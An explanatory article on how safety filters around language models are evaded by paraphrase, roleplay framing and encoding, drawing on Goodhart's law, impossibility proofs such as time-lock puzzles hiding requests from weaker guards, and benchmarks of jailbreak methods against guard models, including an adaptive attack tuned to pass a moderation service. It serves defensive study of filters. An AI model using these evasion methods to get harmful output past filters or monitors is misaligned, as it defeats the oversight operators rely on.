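# How keyword and semantic safety filters are evaded by paraphrase, roleplay framing and encoding

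## What safety filters measure and how rewording misleads them

A safety filter is a program that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI system and blocks what the system's operator does not allow. Companies that run chatbots and other services on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) use filters to block requests for help with fraud, violence or weapons, and also for routine tasks such as keeping a shop's chatbot from swearing. Users who want a forbidden answer often keep the purpose of the request but reword it, set it inside a story, or encode it in different characters. Researchers call it a jailbreak when such a request gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have prevented.

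Email spam filters faced much of this problem earlier. A filter that blocks the word "Viagra" works well until a seller writes "vi@gra", which any recipient can still read but the filter has no rule for. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes the cycle that followed. Filter makers learned to detect broken-up words, spammers moved on to new tricks, and the makers rebuilt their filters by hand each time.

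### Where the filters sit

The target model is the model that answers the user. An input filter checks the request before the target model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. *SoK*, a survey of such guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), adds a third type, which inspects the target model's internal signals during generation. Refusal training teaches the target model itself to decline harmful requests, so it needs no separate filter. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, by Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), describes these defenses as layers, with safety training innermost, the operator's standing instructions to the model in the middle, and filters on the outside.

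A disguised request has to get past every layer of defense. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail returns "allow" and a judge finds the target model's response harmful. Their pass guardrail rate is the share of attempts that get past the filter, and their attack success rate is the share that also produce a harmful answer. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of disguised requests and the target model, without the filter, would answer 10% of them. If the two failures are independent, 1% of attempts succeed, but if the same disguises fool both, 10% do. The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns that detection models may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor, so the lower figure should not be assumed without testing.

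An output filter has an advantage against disguised requests because it checks the target model's answer, which may be in plain words even when the user's request is not.

### How a filter reaches a verdict

A keyword filter blocks text that matches a list of words, phrases or character patterns. The method is old but still sold. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, customers of Amazon's cloud service can list up to 10,000 items of at most three words each, and the filter looks for exact matches in both prompts and responses. An exact-match filter for "Viagra" misses "vi@gra" but blocks a patient's question to a doctor about Viagra's side effects.

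A semantic classifier learns from labelled examples instead of relying on a word list. Its developers collect texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and training adjusts numerical weights until harmful examples get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The classifier uses those weights to score each new text, and the system blocks the text if its score reaches a set threshold. A classifier that is itself a language model working beside the target model is called a guard model. Operators often combine filter types. AWS, for example, offers word lists, customer-defined topics to avoid, and a detector for jailbreak attempts in the same product.

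Dalvi and colleagues studied a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and uses the ratio of the two rates as evidence. In an invented example, "Viagra" occurs in 2% of spam and 0.01% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 200 to 1. If half of all mail is spam and the other words in the message are neutral, the odds that the message is spam are 200 to 1. The filter adds up the logarithms of such ratios, so the score is ln 200, about 5.3.

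The threshold depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If blocking a legitimate message does 100 times as much damage as delivering a piece of spam, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed 100 to 1, which is a score of about 4.6. The "Viagra" message scores 5.3, so the filter blocks it. The filter has never counted the string "vi@gra", so the string adds nothing to the score, which falls to 0, and the message goes through.

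### Harm, score and threshold

In symbols, let *x* be a text and *h(x)* the harm that the policy is about. The filter has no access to *h(x)*. It computes a score *s(x)* from features of the text and blocks when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. Someone with a harmful request *x* that the filter blocks looks for another text *x′* such that

*h(x′)* = *h(x)* and *s(x′)* < *t*.

The intended reader must also still understand *x′*, a condition the symbols leave out. Dalvi and colleagues note that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. With a language model, the intended reader is the target model, and the more kinds of disguised text it can interpret, the more texts satisfy the condition. Improving the target model can therefore make an unchanged filter less effective.

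Operators can adjust *t*, and commercial products expose it as a setting. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a classifier that rates its confidence that a text is harmful as none, low, medium or high. A higher filter strength means a lower threshold, so "Low" blocks only text rated high, "Medium" also blocks text rated medium, and "High" also blocks text rated low.

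Lowering *t* catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The share of harmless requests that a filter blocks is its false positive rate. Because harmless requests are usually far more numerous, even a small rate can mean many blocked requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At one threshold, the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it blocks 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it catches 95% with a false positive rate of 3%, so it blocks 50 more harmful requests and 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 400 harmless requests for each additional harmful one.

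Disguised words make the trade-off worse. The "vi@gra" message scores 0, the same as a message made up of neutral words, so the operator can't catch it by moving *t* alone without also blocking ordinary mail. The patient's message to a doctor is harmless but scores 5.3, so no value of *t* classifies both messages correctly. The operator has to change *s* instead, for instance by converting text to a standard form before scoring it (normalisation), so that "@" becomes "a" and the old rule applies again.

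Testers cannot observe *h(x)* directly either, so they rely on scores from human graders or another model. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) used a single harmfulness classifier both to block content and to grade the system, so harmful behaviour that the classifier mislabelled as harmless was neither blocked nor counted as a failure. Attack success rates therefore mean little unless readers know who or what graded the outputs.

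### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The gap between *s* and *h* is an example of a more general problem. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

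Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. In their setting, a regulator cannot observe its goal *G*, so it uses a proxy *M* and admits only cases where *M* reaches a cutoff *c*. A safety filter works the same way with the inequality reversed. The operator wants harmless text but has to rely on the score, so it admits whatever scores below *t*.

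In the **regressional** effect, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Selecting for high proxy values also selects for noise that raises them, so the selected cases turn out worse on the goal than their proxy values suggest. For example, a few of the emails with the lowest spam scores are spam that happened to contain no telltale words. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects and say that no inexact measure can avoid it.

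In the **extremal** case, the relation between proxy and goal held where it was observed, but selection pushes cases outside that region. The relation can fail there because the model was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or because the world works differently in the new region. Their example of a faulty measurement is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds the range it was designed for.

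In the causal case, the proxy and the goal are correlated because of some causal structure, and an intervention breaks that structure. For example, a teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the measure without improving what students have learned.

In the **adversarial** case, an agent whose aims differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the agent as working through the other three statistical patterns rather than a fourth: it makes noise worse, moves cases out of the familiar region, or intervenes on causes. One subtype is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In the formal version, the agent changes a cause of the measure that was constant when the regulator set up the scheme. The spelling of "Viagra" was constant in this way until filters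 gave sellers a reason to vary it.

### Which variant fits which change

Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss safety filters, so what follows is an interpretation. Their adversarial variant covers all three kinds of rewording, because the person doing the rewording has different aims from the operator. It is more useful to ask which of the other mechanisms that person exploits.

Paraphrase means saying the same thing in other words, as when a seller writes "a tablet for men" instead of naming the brand. Causal Goodhart fits this case best. The wish to sell pills leads to the harm, and it also used to lead sellers to name the brand, so the name was good evidence. Omitting the name doesn't remove the wish. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of the scoring models that developers use in training, gives the parallel example of answer length. Longer answers may be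 better on average because informative answers run long, but a system that selects for length gets length without the information. Paraphrase evades a keyword filter whenever the synonym is missing from its list. Developers build semantic classifiers to cope with synonyms, and paraphrase evades them only to the extent that their scores still depend on wording that accompanies harm without being part of it.

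Encoding means writing a request in another character form, cipher, code or language that the target model can still read. "Vi@gra" is a very mild example. This looks like extremal Goodhart, because the filter learned its weights on ordinary text and the encoded message lies outside that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate. NIST uses the term "mismatched generalisation" for inputs that fall outside a model's safety training but within the range of what it can understand. The word "extremal" is slightly misleading, because the "vi@gra" message has unusual text but an ordinary score.

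Roleplay framing means placing a request inside a story, a persona or a hypothetical case. The pill advertisement, for example, could become a short story about a man who orders the tablets and is delighted. Legitimate fiction contains crime, cruelty and drugs, so a filter that allows it has to give such texts low scores. A harmful request in the same form then gets the same scores, and no threshold can separate the two. Regressional Goodhart is the closest match, because the score tracks harm imperfectly and the sender chooses a form of text where the error is known to be large.

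This last assignment is the weakest of the three. Dong and colleagues group "scenario shift" with "encoding shift" because both move a request into an area where the model follows instructions well but has few safeguards, which would make roleplay framing extremal too. NIST classifies roleplay under competing objectives, meaning that a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. That conflict arises in the target model, and a separate classifier may not have it, since it never has to follow the user's instructions. The overlap with fiction may also be partly a defect of particular scores. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes safety-related features inside a language model that distinguish what someone is doing with harmful material from how the request frames it, such as through a creative narrative. A filter that used this distinction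 could in principle score the act and discount the story. The assignment of paraphrase is also disputable, since NIST puts synonym swapping in the same class as encoding.

### Whether "Goodhart" adds anything to "evasion"

Research on spam and malware detection already had a term for this, "evasion attack", which the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) defines as manipulating input data to get past a trained classifier at the time of use. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) formally states the attacker's aim as getting the lowest possible classifier score within a limit on changes. For spam, that limit keeps the message's meaning intact. This is the model of *h*, *s* and *t* given above.

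A sceptic can also question how well Goodhart's law fits filter evasion. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the relation between a proxy and the goal the optimiser *intends*. A spammer never intended the filter's goal, so the spammer's case fits only their adversarial category, which the blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* calls too broad to be of much use. The same post argues that regressional Goodhart is not a Goodhart effect at all, because the relation between proxy and goal doesn't collapse. Tall people are better at basketball on average, and that stays true when a coach selects for height, even if the tallest recruit is not the best player. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had itself called the adversarial kind less clear than the rest, and that his later work treats failures among several agents as single-agent failures caused by misaligned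 goals or poor coordination. Current alignment research mostly applies the law to a different situation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), for example, uses it to describe training that pushes too hard on a proxy for what people want, with no outsider trying to evade anything.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies the law to prediction models whose subjects can manipulate their own data at a cost. If that cost rises with the square of the manipulation, each person shifts a feature by an amount proportional to the weight the model puts on it. The most predictive features in the training data are therefore the first to become unreliable, as happened with the word "Viagra" in spam filtering. The paper also shows how to correct for this by fitting the model to the data as they will look after people manipulate them. The correction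 carries over poorly to safety filters because it relies on everyone manipulating in a predictable way. Most chatbot users disguise nothing, so a filter that assumed that everyone was disguising something would penalize honest users.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) also starts from Goodhart's law. It describes a game in which one player publishes a classifier *f*, and the other may alter an input before *f* classifies it. The first player scores a point when the output for the altered input matches the true label *h* of the original. The second alters the input only if acceptance is worth more than the effort of altering it, so the designer has to consider how hard each feature is to change. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines improvement as a change in the true label. By this definition, a seller who responds to the filter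 by no longer selling pills has improved, while one who respells the pill's name has only gamed the filter. According to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), classifiers that rely on spurious correlations encourage gaming, whereas using features that cause the outcome keeps the error bounded as people adapt.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. Under the weak form, further optimisation of the measure does not help the goal, while under the strong form it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. Spam is a rough analogue of the strong form. Pharmacists and patients spell "Viagra" correctly, so "vi@gra" is better evidence of spam than the correct spelling, but the filter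 scores it as an innocent word.

The concept of evasion is enough for testing a filter, which means counting what gets through and measuring how much effort that takes. Goodhart's law is more useful earlier, when someone has to decide which features a score should rest on. In an experiment on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues assumed that spammers would be very reluctant to remove a link to a malicious site, since the message loses its purpose without it. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when there was little gaming. Respelling a word, by contrast, takes a spammer almost no effort. In a request to a language model, it is much harder to identify a feature that the user couldn't remove without defeating the request's purpose.

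## Theoretical limits on filtering text

The filters described so far fail because they score text on features that a user can change without changing the purpose of the request. Better training data might prevent some of these failures, but several groups of researchers have proved that certain kinds of filters cannot prevent them all. The proofs start from different assumptions, which determine how far each result applies to the filters companies use.

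### Predicting what a program does

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) treat filtering as a problem in the theory of computation. They distinguish rules about form, such as a ban on listed slurs, from rules about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for crime. Their first argument covers a special case of rules about meaning, in which the text is a computer program and the rule concerns what the program does when it runs.

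A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs do (as opposed to how their code is written) that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

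No filter can block every malicious program and pass every harmless one, for the same reason that no checker can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "tulip". Suppose such a checker existed. Given any program *P*, someone could write a new program that runs *P* with its output switched off and then prints "tulip". The new program prints "tulip" if and only if *P* stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

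Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can output any finite string, an error-free filter exists if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but rules about whether a statement is true, what a program does, or what a text would lead a perfectly literal reader to do are not, at least in the idealised versions that the proofs cover. Every filter for an undecidable rule misjudges infinitely many strings, and a filter that lets no forbidden string through also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. These limits also apply when the filter is a language model, since a language model is an algorithm.

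These proofs need texts of unlimited length, but real models have length limits. The number of possible texts is therefore finite, and a filter could in principle be a table with the correct verdict for each one. Nobody could build this table, because there are about 10<sup>143</sup> strings of just 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, but the obstacle is its size, not undecidability. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real computers, and point instead to malware detection, where predicting the behaviour of programs is hard in practice. That is a fair point, but it rests on experience rather than the theorem. In a later version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, add that attackers may have no reliable way to find the undecidable cases, and that requiring verification in every case may be too conservative.

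### Rewriting that keeps the meaning

Glukhov and colleagues make a different argument for texts of limited length. A rewriting is invertible if the reader can recover the original exactly, as with a cipher. The argument assumes that the model can apply any invertible rewriting the user describes, and that the output filter has no information about which rewriting, if any, the user can undo. It also assumes that a forbidden text stays forbidden after any rewriting the user can undo, because the user ends up with the same information.

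A chatbot running a guessing game must not reveal the answer, "tulip", and a filter checks its replies. If the player and the chatbot share a private word list in which "chair" stands for "tulip", the reply "chair" reveals the answer, so the filter should block it. But another list could use "spoon" or "window" instead, and the filter has no access to any of the lists. To ensure that the answer never gets through, it has to block every word.

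The general proof has the same structure. Let *P* be the set of permitted texts among all texts of at most *n* symbols, and suppose *P* contains some of these texts but not all.

1. Choose a group of permitted texts and an equally large group of forbidden ones, and pair them off. The pairing is an invertible rewriting *g*.
2. Every permitted text *x* in the group is then *g(y)* for some forbidden text *y*, and the model could have produced *x* by applying *g* to *y*.
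3. The user may know how to undo *g*. In that case *x* is forbidden, which contradicts the choice of *x* as permitted.

So *P* is either empty or contains every text, and the filter has to block everything or nothing.

This proof depends mostly on the word "may". It counts an output as forbidden if some user could conceivably have a code that gives it a forbidden meaning, which is true of every output. Filters in practice work with probabilities, and the probability that an ordinary customer who reads "chair" has a private code for it is tiny. The theorem rules out certainty but does not establish how often a filter will be wrong.

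The rewriting argument also seems to clash with the table of verdicts, since both concern texts of limited length and only one of them allows a perfect filter. Amer and colleagues explain that their rule is defined by a fixed set of strings, while the rule in the rewriting argument depends on what the recipient can decode. A rule like "Never output the string 'tulip'" is easy to enforce, but most safety policies are closer to "Never let the player learn the answer", which is not.

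Glukhov and colleagues list further limits. In 2023 they noted that models often made mistakes when following such instructions. In their 2024 version they called GPT-4's ability to transform text impressive, and later models have made it more realistic to assume that the instructions will be followed. Attackers usually do not know in advance which outputs the filter permits, so they cannot tailor the code to them. The theorem also covers only filters that judge the output by itself, not classifiers that read it together with the request, because the request may contain the rewriting instructions. The only method they offer with a firm guarantee is restricting the model to a list of approved outputs, which removes most of the reason for using a language model.

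### Filters weaker than the model

An input filter usually has to run quickly and use little compute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that these limits can make a filter fail. In their setting, the filter's developers can send prompts to the target model and study its answers, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings (black-box access). The filter must accept nearly all prompts from an "innocent prompt generator", a program that imitates honest users, because a filter that blocked everything would be safe but useless. These harmless prompts must be varied enough that a disguised prompt can be hidden among them.

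Under the theorem, any such generator has an adversarial counterpart of similar speed whose prompts make some target model produce harmful output. A filter that runs much faster than that model can do at most slightly better than guessing at telling the two generators' prompts apart.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced these in 1996 as a way to send a message into the future. The sender can make a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computation to solve it. Their version squares a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a number *n*. For example, with *n* = 77, squaring ten times from 2 gives the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of the squarings by computing 6 × 10 = 60, finding that 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 leaves a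 remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculating 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. In real puzzles, *n* is the product of primes so large that nobody can find them from *n*. The only known method is then to do the squarings one after another, and extra processors do not help because each squaring needs the previous result. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, but decades of work in cryptography have not produced one for ordinary computers.

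In the proof, the harmful request is hidden in such a puzzle, which replaces the random numbers a language model uses to choose the words of a prompt. The target model can recover the puzzle from the wording, take the time to solve it and carry out the request. A filter without that time cannot distinguish the puzzle from random numbers, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The argument depends on how much less computing power the filter has than the model. If the model has time for *t* sequential steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than *t<sup>ε</sup>* steps, where *ε* is some constant between 0 and 1 that the theorem does not specify. If *ε* were ½ and the model had a million steps, the theorem would apply to filters with far fewer than a thousand steps. It would not cover a filter with 100,000, a tenth as many as the model. The conference version,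 *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), defends the assumption of a gap by pointing out that Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots, partly because a larger guard would add delay and cost. This difference in size does not by itself establish the difference in sequential steps that the theorem requires.

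The theorem's second limit is that it proves only that a bad model exists. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the notes from an MIT lecture Gluch gave on the result, explains that the proof builds a new, malicious model around an honest one and does not show that any given deployed model is open to attack. The theorem doesn't support the broader claim in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that there will always seem to be a way through, whatever walls developers build.

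Ball and colleagues admit that their model behaves in a contrived way, but give two reasons to take the result seriously. The first is that an outside body that cannot inspect a company's model would need a filter that works on every model, and a single counterexample rules that out. The second is that flaws that seem theoretical can be exploited. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The first reason is strong for a regulator who distrusts the developer, but much weaker for a developer who filters its own model and has no motive to build a puzzle-solver into it. Still, a model that follows instructions well may do some decoding even if nobody designed it to. Quanta Magazine reports that a follow-up study got forbidden requests past the protections of several commercial chatbots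 by using text that the models could decode and the filters could not.

A related limit applies to filters that rewrite a prompt before passing it on. Ball and colleagues show that if a hidden watermark can survive a given class of edits to a text, a hidden request can survive them too. Normalisation rewrites prompts in this way, so it can undo the disguises its designers expected but is not guaranteed to undo every disguise.

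### Filters with a limited number of queries

Training a model to refuse usually makes harmful answers less likely, but not impossible. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call training *support-preserving* if every answer that had a nonzero probability before training still has a nonzero probability afterwards. If 10% of a model's answers to a request were harmful and training makes harmful answers a thousand times rarer, 0.01% are still harmful.

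Their *bounded filter* is meant to catch this remainder. For each request, it may query the target model at most *q* times, for example by sampling several candidate answers or reading off their probabilities. It then selects one output, whereas other filters pass or block a single text. The limit *q* applies to the defender's calls to the model, not to an attacker's attempts, which are covered by separate results on linear filters.

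Let *ρ* be the rate of harmful outputs that remain after filtering. The paper's central proposition says that if training preserves support and some harmful answers had a positive probability to begin with, then for every budget *q* there is a constant *c<sub>q</sub>* such that every bounded filter satisfies

*ρ* ≥ *c<sub>q</sub>* > 0.

In practice, this limit may be too small to concern an operator. Suppose each sampled answer has a 10% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, and the filter recognises harm perfectly but must return one of the samples. With four samples, it fails only when all four are harmful, which happens once in 10,000 requests. With eight, it fails once in 100 million. Adding samples keeps lowering the rate, though it never reaches zero.

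The proposition is also too strong if read literally. A filter that ignores the samples and always returns "I can't help with that" has a harmful rate of zero at any budget. The proposition lacks a condition that excludes such a filter, such as a requirement to return one of the samples, or the rule in Ball and colleagues that the filter must accept harmless prompts.

Two theorems in the appendix, for which Dutt and colleagues give only proof sketches, help explain the difficulty. The first assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, there are models whose harmfulness depends on a feature that no efficient black-box filter can detect. The second covers filters that learn about the model only through statistical estimates. It gives a worst-case harmful rate at least proportional to *d/m*, where *m* is the number of queries and *d* measures how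 complicated the line between harmful and harmless can be. Doubling the queries halves this bound, so it approaches zero as the number of queries grows.

The experiments in the same paper used budgets of 1, 4, 16 and 64 queries. With a filter that chose the sample with the fewest suspicious keywords, the harmful rate for Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, fell from 42% at one query to 28% at 16 and 26% at 64. For Nemotron-3-Super, with 120 billion parameters, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau above zero, but the larger model's rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries, so a slow decline fits the numbers about as well. They also labelled harm with keyword rules, without human graders, and say that the measured floors are not definitive lower bounds. The figures do suggest that the filter's ability to recognise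 a bad sample was more of a problem than the number of samples. Typical harmful answers that got through included ones with an educational framing, a weakness one would expect from a keyword score.

### Hard cases and ordinary requests

These results are all about worst cases. Factoring a product of two huge primes is so hard that time-lock puzzles depend on it, but half of all whole numbers are even and so have an obvious factor of 2. Similarly, the existence of requests that no filter can classify doesn't show how common they are in real use. A filter could be wrong about infinitely many strings that nobody ever sends, and Amer and colleagues state that their theorem gives no positive lower bound on the average error.

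Attackers choose their requests, however, and the results differ in how much they help an attacker find ones that evade a filter. For rules about what programs do, someone who has the filter's code can in theory write a program that runs the filter on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies, so the filter misjudges it. The rewriting argument doesn't require access to the filter's code, and Glukhov and colleagues think attackers could exploit it reliably. The cryptographic proof also includes a procedure for making its hard prompts, but they work only on a model that can and will open them.

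One reply is to make the filter as capable as the model, which the time-lock theorem does not rule out. Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that this is still unattractive, because if the filter could be trusted, the operator could use it to answer the user, and if it could not, the operator would have to align it, which is the original problem. The first reason is less convincing when the filter is a copy of the model with a narrower job, since a system can be good at judging requests without being what customers want to talk to. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. Their theorem shows that much weaker filters can fail, but not that a filter with half the model's resources must fail or that one with equal resources would succeed.

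Access to the model's internals is another way around the black-box theorems. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards are the best option for someone with only black-box access, but that they miss information inside the model. It proposes detecting harm from the model's internal states instead. If a model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, those states may contain some trace of the decoded meaning. Glukhov and colleagues object that such signals are only proxies for the content of a text, with their own errors and weaknesses. Their objection means that these signals can't guarantee detection, but a proxy that is harder to manipulate than wording would still be an improvement.

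Filtering the output helps against disguised requests unless the answer is also encoded, a case covered by the rewriting argument. Ball and colleagues also have a theorem on the limits of output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the target model. It concerns answers whose harm lies in consequences that the filter cannot work out but that eventually emerge in the world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise in the answer. The theorem therefore matters mainly for advice whose effects even an expert would struggle to foresee, and little for a fraudulent email in plain English.

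The last reply is to accept some errors. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 defence by Goldwasser and colleagues for classifiers that are allowed to answer "I do not know". It looks for two rules that both fit the training data but disagree about the new input, and abstains if it finds them. It is guaranteed to rarely abstain on honest inputs and rarely give a wrong answer on adversarial ones, provided the true rule belongs to a known family of limited complexity. Nobody has shown that harmfulness in ordinary language meets this condition. When the classifier abstains, someone must still review the request or refuse it.

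Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy set a maximum error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary, instead of requiring that a system never produce content with a certain meaning or effect. The policy has to specify the adversary because an error rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to how the filter will perform against someone who searches for its mistakes. For rules that must hold without exception, they suggest enforcing them on actions. A monitor that sees each action of a running program before it takes effect can stop the program from deleting a file, without having to predict from the code whether it would try. A monitor can't do the same for a chatbot's answer when the harm comes from what a reader later does with it.

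## Benchmark tests of filters on disguised requests

Measuring the kind of error rate that Amer and colleagues recommend requires a test. Researchers usually give a filter the same harmful requests in plain and disguised form and compare how many it catches in each. They also need to include harmless requests, since a filter that blocks everything would catch all the harmful ones, disguised or not.

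### Known disguises against known filters

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models together with safety filters, whereas many jailbreak studies attack a model with no filter around it. They merged five public test sets, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They disguised the harmful requests with up to ten published methods, sent them to seven target models, and ran six filters on the requests and, where the filter supported it, on the answers. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

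Nearly every method was caught by at least one filter. The best filter was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model prompted to judge the text without further training. When o3 checked both the request and the answer, no more than 9% of the disguised requests got past it for any combination of method and target model. Without filters, several of the methods succeed more than 90% of the time against some models, so Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical threat.

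The same team measured each filter on undisguised requests:

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.455 |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 96% | 6% | 0.028 |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.030 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

(The paper's text gives the times in milliseconds, but a reasoning model cannot return a verdict in seven milliseconds, so the seconds in its table must be right.)

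PromptGuard, a small classifier for jailbreaks and planted instructions, blocked every harmless request, so its near-perfect record on disguised harmful requests doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. The main evidence that a filter can catch nearly all disguised requests is therefore o3's result, but o3 wrongly blocked one in seven harmless requests. These were hard to classify because they shared topics with harmful ones. For example, the filters wrongly flagged a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved over recent decades.

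In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured a false positive rate of only 0.6% for PromptGuard on 1,000 harmless prompts. Their prompts were everyday tasks, such as writing to a professor about a deadline, which explains only part of the difference between the two teams' results. PromptGuard also sorts text into three classes (benign, injection and jailbreak), and the teams may have counted the injection class differently. A false positive rate means little unless readers know which harmless prompts were tested and what counted as a block.

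The 9% for o3 is what Wang and colleagues call a pass guardrail rate, which includes requests that got past the filter but that the target model then refused. For one small open model, Mistral-7B, Xin and colleagues also compared whether each attack succeeded with whether each filter detected it from the request alone. One method combines paraphrase with roleplay framing by rewording a request and nesting it in a scenario. It drew harmful answers to about 85% of the requests. OpenAI's moderation service missed the disguised request in 53 of those 85 cases, Llama Guard in 10 and o3 in 2.

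None of these methods took the filter into account. In a smaller test, the team changed an automated method so that it kept revising a request until the answer was harmful and also passed OpenAI's moderation service. Success against Mistral-7B rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter, so the filter reduced success much more when the attack ignored it. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. Xin and colleagues take this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking take more work even for an adaptive attacker. They do, but one or two extra rounds of an automated search add little work.

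### Requests the filter has not met before

The 417 requests and the ten methods came from published work, so developers could have trained their filters on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Each prompt had a label saying whether a filter should refuse it, so no judge had to read answers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones.

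These two accuracy figures are hard to compare directly because the public set has 800 prompts to refuse and 500 to allow, while the new set has 135 and 10. A permissive filter can be right about hundreds of harmless prompts in the first set but at most 10 in the second, so its accuracy drops even if it catches the same share of harmful ones. That share can be calculated from Young's totals. The accuracy of Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell only from about 22% to 19%. Qwen3Guard's share fell from about 91% to about 30%, so the different mix of prompts doesn't fully explain its lower accuracy.

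The new set also favors strict filters, since one that blocked every prompt would have scored 93% on it. The two models whose accuracy fell least, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B, each wrongly blocked more than a third of the harmless prompts. Young suggests they may be the better choice where new attacks are likely, but an operator who chose them would turn away many ordinary users.

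Young favours contamination as the explanation for Qwen3Guard's fall, meaning that the public test prompts, or close copies, were in its training data, but accepts that the evidence does not prove this. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in that they mostly avoid openly harmful words and give a professional or personal reason for asking. In some, the harm is hard to find. One comes from a customer who wants a late refund after a bereavement, and another from a locksmith's apprentice who asks how lockpicking works. A filter may be right to let such prompts through, because they may be mislabelled as harmful. Young also wrote the prompts with particular weaknesses in mind, so they are not a random sample of what attackers might send.

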